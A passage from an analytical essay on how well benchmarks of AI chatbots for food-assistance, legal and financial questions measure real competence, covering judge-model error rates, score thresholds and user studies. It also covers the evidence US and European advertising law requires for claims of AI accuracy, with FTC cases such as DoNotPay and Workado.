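|---|---|---|
| One question and one answer | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 68.1% with both. By October 12, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%.

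Vals AI attributes the large gain from conversation to models asking follow-up questions, as a caseworker would. That is plausible, but the published sample conversation doesn't support it. In the sample, a person asks how long the food benefits on her card will last after she stops being eligible in Missouri. The model asks her nothing, while the simulated user asks five sets of further questions. The simulated user's instructions also contain the expected answer, so it could steer the conversation towards the points the judge will check, which a real person wouldn't know. The second reply also gives the model a lot more space to meet criteria.

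GPT-5.5 was chosen to simulate users because it followed its instructions with 99.89% fidelity. That shows it rarely contradicted its notes, but it may still behave differently from real people who need food assistance, who may forget their income, misunderstand a question or give up after the first long reply. Vals AI could measure how much this affects the scores by having real applicants hold some of the same conversations and comparing the results.

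GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63% on Public Benefits Bench but got 95.0% of the amounts exactly right on PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can calculate taxes and benefits for 100 households. The amount of information in the question may also explain this gap. The tests measure different skills, because calculating benefits doesn't require knowing how a county office reschedules interviews. A company that quoted only the PolicyBench score would give a poor picture of how well the model answers people's questions about benefits.

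Missing facts matter in law too. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) introduces a test of 19 models on 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. The test covers whether a model recognises that a legal question is ambiguous. A chatbot needs this ability when a tenant forgets to mention the list of damage.

The AI judge's errors make the food-assistance scores uncertain. Experts graded 124 criteria across 20 answers, and Vals AI compared their verdicts with those of four candidate judges. It chose Claude Opus 4.7, which agreed with the experts on 80.6% of criteria. The other three agreed on 79.0% to 79.8%, or one or two fewer criteria.

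The published breakdown adds up to 122 criteria. As the grader, Opus 4.7 failed 15 of the 82 criteria that the experts passed and passed 7 of the 40 that the experts failed, so both error rates are about 18%. If these rates hold for Claude Opus 5's answers, the Rogan-Gladen correction raises its score from 77% to 93%, with a 95% interval from 80% to 100%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 122 verdicts come from only 20 answers.

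The rates may well not hold for Claude Opus 5, because the experts graded answers by GPT-5.5. The two highest-scoring models in October came from Anthropic, which also makes the judge. If the judge gives Claude models more false passes than it gave GPT-5.5, the corrected score is too high. Vals AI concluded in June that every model fell short of what people need. That may be right, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on a small test of the judge.

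Where models fail is more informative than their overall score. According to the experts, models struggled with local procedures, recent rule changes, and questions that combine several rules. Some of the information needed to answer these questions isn't public, so even a more capable model couldn't find it by searching.

### The 80% threshold for legal help

In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published a similar test of how well models help people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports the results for 23 models on 252 scenarios. Another 252 scenarios remain private. Legal-aid experts helped develop the scenarios, which involve the law of six US states. The models could search the web and ask questions, and GPT-5 played the person seeking help. An automated judge called Decider v1.2 graded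 each conversation against rubrics written by experts.

Qwen 3.8 Max came first with 76.37%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 74.94% and Muse Wonder Full with 74.68%. The differences among these three were within the margin of error. Vals AI had set 80% as its threshold for a dependable first contact, and all 23 models fell below it.

Models met 78% to 87% of criteria when they had to explain legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% when they had to identify a particular local service, such as a legal-aid office. Most gave a national directory instead. A tenant would then have to work out which of the listed organisations covers her area and takes housing cases.

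An overall threshold can hide this weakness. Suppose referrals made up a tenth of the criteria in another test. A model that met half of the referral criteria and 87% of the others would score 83% and pass, even though it often failed to direct people to the right office. Separate thresholds for explanations and referrals would be more useful to a court deciding whether to put a chatbot on its website.

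EconoTimes gives no reason for the 80% threshold and doesn't compare Decider's verdicts with lawyers' verdicts. Both omissions matter because the result is so close to the threshold. If Decider had the same error rates as the judge in the food-assistance test, even perfect answers would score only 82%, and a model would have to meet 97% of the criteria to reach 80%. Decider may be much more accurate than that, but without a validation study, a reader can't tell whether the best model missed the threshold because of its answers or because of Decider's errors.

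A pass mark on an average score needs a justification from outside the benchmark, as the thresholds in EverydayBench showed. Vals AI could give the same scenarios to staff at court self-help centres, who are often the first people someone contacts for legal help. If the staff scored 75%, a threshold of 80% would be too strict for testing whether a chatbot can match existing services. Alternatively, legal-aid lawyers could mark which answers they would be content for a client to rely on, and Vals AI could set the threshold at the score that best separates those answers from the rest. The best justification would be evidence that people get better outcomes from systems that score above the threshold than from those below it.

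Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures are preparing a fuller report, which may answer some of these questions. They also released a companion test of financial advice on November 13. Its main finding, reported in NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026), is again that the answers leave out critical details.

People who work directly with the public could help decide which omissions matter. *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* proposes 22 criteria for answers about civil legal problems. Legal-aid lawyers, court self-help staff and managers of legal help websites reviewed the criteria.

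### What people would otherwise have done

A chatbot benefits someone only if they end up better off than they would have been without it. The same chatbot, with the same score, can therefore help one group and harm another. In this invented example, 450 of every 1,000 tenants who use a chatbot recover their deposits:

| What the tenants would otherwise do | Deposits recovered without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Effect |
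|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 450 | +250 |
| Search the web | 430 | 450 | +20 |
| Wait for an adviser | 600 | 450 | −150 |

The benchmarks do not measure the middle column, but other evidence suggests that many people would get little or no help. EconoTimes cites a 2022 Legal Services Corporation study, which found that low-income Americans received no help or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Legal-aid organisations turned away 49% of requests. Even a perfect referral is therefore less useful, since the office the chatbot recommends may have no room for another client.

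Vals AI reports that callers to state food assistance offices routinely wait more than an hour, and it considers about 13 minutes of model time per question impractical. That might be true for someone who could find the answer on a state website in two minutes, but a 13-minute wait could be a great improvement for someone who can't stay on the phone during working hours. Claude Opus 5, the October leader, took about 30 minutes per question.

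Vals AI advises states to direct residents away from chatbots and towards trusted sources. Whether this would help depends on how often those sources give a complete and correct answer, and how many people give up before reaching one. The benchmark tested only AI models, so it has no score for caseworkers or state websites. Vals AI could have caseworkers answer a sample of the questions and grade them with the same rubrics. It would also have to count callers who never get through.

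Claude Opus 5 cost $3.95 per test conversation, while MiMo V2.6 Pro cost $0.08 and scored 68.94%. A state with a fixed budget could offer the cheaper model to nearly 50 times as many people. Whether that would do more good depends on the cheaper model's mistakes.

Bean and colleagues' study is so valuable mainly because its control group used a realistic alternative to the chatbots. Without that group, a reader would know only that chatbot users were often wrong. Such comparisons are getting harder. AI summaries in search results were still in limited use when the study ran in 2024, but a control group that searches the web today will often be using a language model too. Researchers can still compare a new chatbot with whatever people currently use, but they need to record what that was.

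An advice service with a waiting list could test a chatbot fairly without denying anyone help. It could offer the chatbot to a random half of the people waiting, let everyone keep their place, and compare how many in each group recover their deposits. The chatbot group should include people who were offered it but didn't use it, since a comparison of users with non-users might mostly reflect who was more organised to begin with. To learn why the chatbot succeeded or failed, the service could also save the conversations and ask people what they understood.

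### Low scores, high scores and harm

A low all-pass rate doesn't by itself show that a chatbot harms people. In the Missouri conversation, the model's answer met only three of five criteria, so it would fail under an all-pass rule. The missing points probably included which of two rules the state uses to remove old benefits. The model told the user it couldn't confirm which rule applied and advised her to spend each deposit within nine months, which would protect her money under either one.

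Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* page describes a study in which 27.5% of 648 simulated conversations with teenagers failed at least one critical safety check. The page rightly states that this is not a rate of harm. A real teenager might ignore a bad reply, or might have had nobody else to talk to. The failures are still a good reason to fix the chatbot, because a developer doesn't need to know how many people a dangerous answer has hurt before correcting it.

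A high criterion pass rate is equally weak evidence of safety. Suppose a chatbot meets 98% of criteria, each answer is graded on seven criteria, and one miss in ten is dangerous. An average answer then has 7 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.014 dangerous misses, or about 14,000 in a million conversations. Another chatbot with the same pass rate might miss only section numbers and polite reminders. Even a perfect pass rate doesn't rule out false statements about things the rubric doesn't cover, like the false statements that the hallucination check found in legal memos.

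Harm can also follow from an answer that deserves full marks. The tenant might read that her landlord can keep repair costs if he sent a list in time, forget that the list arrived in week seven, and drop a claim she would have won. Grading the answer with a rubric wouldn't reveal her mistake, because the answer is right. A researcher who asked her afterwards what she planned to do would discover it.

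Publishers can make their results more useful by separately reporting errors that could harm someone's finances, health or legal rights. Vals AI plans something similar for food assistance, because a wrong answer about eligibility matters far more than a missing one about an office's opening hours. Specialists can judge how serious an error would be if someone relied on it, but only a study with users can establish how often people rely on wrong answers.

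## Evidence needed for advertising claims of competence

A company that advertises a benchmark score has to meet a legal standard as well as a scientific one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under that ban, before an advertiser publishes a factual claim, it must have substantiation, meaning evidence that gives it a reasonable basis for the claim. A company that tests its product only after someone complains has already broken the rule, even if the product passes.

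### How much evidence the law requires

The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC lists the factors it weighs, including the harm a false claim could cause, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. A claim that a chatbot gives good legal advice needs more support than a claim about its sense of humour, because a tenant who relies on bad advice could lose her deposit. An advertisement that gives a figure also implies that someone measured it. "98% accurate" therefore needs a test of accuracy, but "your brilliant assistant" probably doesn't, because few readers would take it as a factual claim.

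Health claims need competent and reliable scientific evidence. Under the FTC's 2022 guidance, a claim that a product improves people's health generally needs support from randomised controlled trials. The maker of a medical chatbot could advertise a benchmark score if it described the score fairly, but it would need a trial to claim that its chatbot helps patients recover faster.

In the European Union, a court or regulator can require a company to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the proof is missing or inadequate. Advertisements that compare products must objectively compare relevant features that others can verify. The UK has similar rules, and its advertising code requires companies to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their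 worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes services that a tenant might well have bought, such as "ironclad" demand letters and complaints for small claims court.

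The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its "AI lawyer" worked at the level of a human lawyer, and never hired attorneys to check the quality of its law-related features. The company's website displayed a quotation that compared the service favourably with human lawyers and credited it to the Los Angeles Times, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site that the newspaper hosts for young people.

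DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025, it had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars it for 20 years from claiming that a product operates like a human lawyer, or performs a service like any other professional, without "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the tests objectively, and the profession must generally accept that such tests give accurate results.

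This definition binds only DoNotPay, but it is a useful guide to what the FTC expects from a company that compares its software with a professional. An AI-graded benchmark could plausibly meet the first condition if lawyers wrote the rubrics and checked a sample of the AI's grades without knowing which product each answer came from. General acceptance is harder to show, because lawyers have no agreed way to test such software. The settlement didn't need to address either point, since DoNotPay had no such test.

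The order also requires DoNotPay to keep for five years any evidence that contradicts or qualifies its claims. If it ran a benchmark ten times and advertised the best result, it would have to keep the other nine results.

The commissioners took care not to discourage legal software. Andrew Ferguson, who later became FTC chairman, wrote that the agency was holding AI companies to the same standard of honesty as any other business. He doubted that the public would benefit from aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly against a system that gave accurate advice, or against a weaker one that its maker advertised honestly. A company can therefore comply by improving its product or by claiming less for it.

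### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a text was AI-generated, but the test behind this claim measured something else. According to the FTC's *Complaint* of August 2025, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold the detector mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, and said it also worked on text from other AI systems, such as Claude and Bard.

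The 98.3% figure came from the students' own tests on academic text. They had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. Workado itself did not test the model on the kind of writing its customers submitted.

Even the FTC blurred the difference between the share of AI texts the detector caught and its overall accuracy. The complaint fairly says that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" at identifying non-academic AI text, but the FTC's press release gives 53% as the accuracy on all general-purpose content. In the students' test, the detector caught 53.2% of the AI texts and classified 74.5% of all texts correctly. If people wrote half of those texts, it must have cleared about 95.8% of the human ones. It would then wrongly accuse about 4%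 of human writers, whereas a coin toss would accuse half. A student accused of cheating needs to know the detector's rate of false accusations, which neither the advertisement nor the press release gives.

Under the proposed order described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado would need evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about how well its detectors work, and would have to describe that evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making the claim. The proposed order did not include a payment. In the final order, the FTC again required evidence at the time of the claim, along with notices to customers and yearly compliance reports.

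The timeliness condition matters because a vendor may replace the language model behind a product after testing it. The case also shows why a benchmark's subject has to match the advertised use. A score on questions about commercial leases is poor evidence that a chatbot advises tenants competently, however accurately the judge graded the answers.

### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts clinical notes for hospitals. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000. These two limits are equal if both rates count the same thing.

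To support a claim that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 notes, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 independent notes without finding a severe error. This is because if they find none in *n* notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. At five minutes per note, the review would take 25,000 hours. If the reviewers overlook a fifth of severe errors, they would need about 375,000 notes. An AI judge could read them all quickly, but someone would first have to show that it catches errors this rare. The result would also depend on what the company counts as severe and whether it counts errors per note, per sentence or per patient.

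The Texas attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate" and settled with Pieces in September 2024. Under the agreement, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI products, it must either explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor assess the product and keep its claims consistent with the findings. The remedy is modest, but the explanation would give hospitals the information they need to judge the metric.

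Pieces paid nothing and disputes the attorney general's account. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one if the company asks. It is an assurance of voluntary compliance, so no court decided whether the rate was accurate. But under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, failure to comply with it is prima facie evidence of a violation, which proves the violation unless the company can rebut it.

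### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC is still acting against false claims about AI products. In August 2026, it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). That case does little to clarify how good a benchmark has to be. The law firm Crowell observed in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

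The FTC has also proposed a policy on the accuracy of AI outputs. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the agency's warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and urge the agency to concentrate on protecting consumers. The proposal addresses model outputs rather than the evidence behind advertisements, but it would give vendors that advertise accuracy more reason to document how and why they changed a model's answers.

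### Four claims from the same evidence

The evidence a vendor needs depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for tenants and has tested it on 200 questions written by housing lawyers. An AI judge found that the chatbot met 82% of the criteria and its best-known rival met 78%. Five housing lawyers, who each answered 40 of the questions, averaged 76%. Other lawyers checked the judge's verdicts on some of the rival's answers. No tenant has taken part in a test. The company is considering four slogans.

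"Scored 82% on a test of 200 tenancy questions" is the easiest claim to defend, but it can still mislead because many readers will assume that 82% of the answers were right. If each question has five criteria and misses are independent, only about 37% of the answers would meet all five (0.82⁵). The company should write "met 82% of the grading criteria" instead. It also needs to check the judge's accuracy on its own chatbot's answers, because the judge's error rates may be different on the rival's.

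A benchmark's name can also suggest more than the test measured. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, describe a press release in which the legal AI company Paxton AI announced "94%+ accuracy" on the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one court case explicitly overruled another, which is so easy that programs that only count words get nearly every item right. A lawyer who read the headline would probably have expected evidence that the product rarely invents cases.

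To claim that its chatbot is "more accurate than its rivals", the company would need to test all the main rivals, and it has tested one. The 4-point lead over that rival may also be due to chance. If the difference between the two products' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, the 95% interval for the lead would be 4 ± 4.2 points, which includes zero. Even a clear lead could come from the judge's bias, especially if the chatbot runs on a model from the same developer as the judge. The lawyers would have to grade samples from both products to rule this out.

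The evidence for "as good as a lawyer" is slightly stronger, although the claim sounds bolder. Suppose the chatbot's leads over the five lawyers had a standard deviation of 8 points. With so few lawyers, the average lead of 6 points would have a 95% interval from −4 to +16. If the company had decided before the test that anything up to 5 points worse counted as equal, the result would support "as good as a lawyer" on these questions, but not "better than a lawyer".

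This slogan is a problem because a tenant expects more from a lawyer than written answers to questions that already include the relevant facts. The DoNotPay order's examples of operating like a lawyer include applying the law to a customer's particular situation and using expertise to avoid complications. A housing lawyer would ask whether the landlord had sent a list of damage, and the test can't show whether the chatbot would. The grading may also favour the chatbot, because longer answers tend to meet more criteria and lawyers may write briefly. An honest version would be "matched five housing lawyers on written answers to 200 tenancy questions".

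The company has none of the evidence it needs to call the chatbot "safe to rely on." If lawyers read all 200 answers and found no dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still be about 1.5%. The claim also covers what happens to people who follow the advice, so the company needs a study with real tenants as well as a count of dangerous answers. It would also have to keep monitoring the chatbot after release, since both the law and the model will change.

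| Claim | Check of the judge | Interval | Human baseline | User study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scored 82% on this test" | On the product's own answers | For the score | Not needed | Not needed |
| "More accurate than its rivals" | On every product's answers | For the difference on the same questions | Not needed | Not needed |
| "As good as a lawyer" | On the product's and the lawyers' answers | Must rule out a deficit larger than a limit set in advance | Enough typical lawyers, under realistic conditions | Needed if tenants will use it without a lawyer |
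| "Safe to rely on" | Mainly for missed dangerous errors | Upper limit on the rate of dangerous errors | The help people would otherwise get | Essential |

### When AI products beat the lawyers

In Vals AI's legal research report of October 2025, every AI product outscored the lawyers, which appears to strongly support the third slogan. *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* (*Legal IT Insider*, 2025) describes the test. Three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT each answered 200 questions on US law. Six law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, helped create the questions. Vals AI scored the answers on accuracy, supporting citations and how easy they were to understand.

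The lawyers averaged 69% overall and the AI products between 74% and 78%. With 200 questions, the standard error of a 69% score is at most 3.3 points, so by the usual rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a lead of more than about 6 points is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The best product's 9-point lead is larger than that, but a 5-point lead could be due to chance. ChatGPT beat the lawyers on all three measures, so the report's weighting of them can't explain its lead.

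Counsel Stack came first by a small margin. It could fairly advertise that it "scored highest of four AI products in Vals AI's July 2025 test of 200 US legal research questions", preferably stating the margin. It couldn't use the result to call itself the most accurate legal research tool, because the market leaders were absent and differences of up to 4 points among the products tested could be chance. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT outscored the lawyers in the study, but the makers of the specialised products could hardly claim a proven advantage over ChatGPT.

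Whether any of the vendors could claim that their product researches the law "as well as a lawyer" depends on who the lawyers were. The article doesn't state how many took part, their experience, their time limit, which databases they could use, who graded the answers or whether the graders knew which ones came from people. A specialist with a day and a full legal library is much harder to match than a generalist with 20 minutes. Without these details, a vendor should claim only a comparison with "the lawyers in this study". Nothing in the study supports the claim "safe to rely on", since an average of 78% is compatible with serious errors in many answers.

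The claims also go out of date. Vals AI ran the tests in the first three weeks of July and published the results on 16 October. A vendor that used those results in a 2026 advertisement would need to show that its current product was at least as good as the version tested.

### The case for public benchmarks

An advertiser that chooses its own test can usually find one on which its product does well. Guha and colleagues argue that this is why the legal market needs public benchmarks. They call the market "illegible", meaning buyers have little public information on how well commonly used products work. For example, Thomson Reuters promoted a research tool as avoiding hallucinations, but an academic study later found them in 33% of the tool's answers. The company replied that its tests showed an error rate of about 10%. Both figures could be right if the questions differed, but outsiders couldn't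 compare them because only the academics had published their questions.

The paper looks at who could run a public benchmark, and finds a serious weakness in every candidate:

| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Money and technical skill | They gain by picking tasks and settings that suit their products |
| Law firms | Knowledge of how lawyers use the tools | They compete with each other, so they gain by keeping results private |
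| Academics | Independence and rigorous methods | They lack money and often can't get access to the products |
| Public bodies | A duty to serve everyone | They lack technical expertise and funding |

Guha and colleagues therefore propose a different institution for each of three budgets. With ample money, an independent body would write its own tests, keep the questions private and repeat the tests regularly. This body would follow the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has evaluated facial recognition systems since 1994. With about a tenth of the full budget, a coordinator could bring together vendors, law firms, academics and public bodies, and give each the decisions it is best placed to make. With about a hundredth, a funder could pay for narrow tests, starting with tools for people who can't afford a lawyer. This third proposal is the most persuasive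 because these users are the least able to check a product themselves.

Cost is a real objection, particularly because the right answer can depend on where someone lives. Guha and colleagues point out that a full test of eviction advice might need questions for every US county, every year. Using 20 questions for each of about 3,100 counties, and paying three experts LexRubric's rates of $44 to $74 each per question, would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million a year. A random sample of 50 counties would cost under $250,000 and give a fair national average, but a tenant in one of the other counties wouldn't know how good the advice is there.

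The paper probably overstates the cost of grading. It assumes that people must check the outputs by hand, and says that no public benchmarks exist for practical work such as legal research. Legal Research Bench and Harvey's public tasks have appeared since the journal accepted the paper in October 2025. An AI judge makes each extra product fairly cheap to test, so a body that tests many products saves the most, because it can spread the cost of the rubrics over all of them.

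Products also change faster than institutions publish. Guha and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2025, and it appeared in July 2026. The paper mentions more than 120 court cases involving citations or law that AI had made up, while Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), a summary published the same day, puts the number at over 1,700. A public benchmark would have to work more like a leaderboard, with dated results and new private questions, than like a journal article.

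The hardest problem is that vendors can decline to take part. Some had signed up to be tested on legal research when Vals AI planned it as part of an earlier report, but withdrew after it became a separate study. Companies that expect to do badly have the most reason to stay out, so the average score of those who remain may overstate how well the whole market performs. Researchers can't always test a product without its maker's help, because many legal tools are available only to law firms and other institutions.

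Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators could require vendors to publish internal results or run particular tests before selling a product. Courts and large law firms could act sooner by making participation in the benchmark a condition of purchase, so that vendors who stayed out would lose sales. The benchmark could also list the companies that refused an invitation. Buyers would then know which companies' accuracy claims nobody independent has checked, although a refusal doesn't prove that a product is bad.

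### What a published claim should disclose

A reader should be able to find the following through a link in the advertisement:

- the exact product version and settings, and the dates of the test
- who wrote, ran and paid for the benchmark, and which competitors were missing
- the number and source of the questions, the field and jurisdiction they cover, and whether the vendor could have trained on them
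- what the percentage counts, such as criteria or whole answers, and how the scoring treats dangerous errors
- who or what graded the answers, with the judge's false passes and false fails on this product's answers
- the 95% interval, the number of runs and, for a comparison, the interval for the difference
- for a claim about professionals, how many took part, their experience, and the time and tools they had
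- any results that weaken the claim, including unpublished runs and subjects where the product did badly
- whether real users took part, and what happened when they followed the advice
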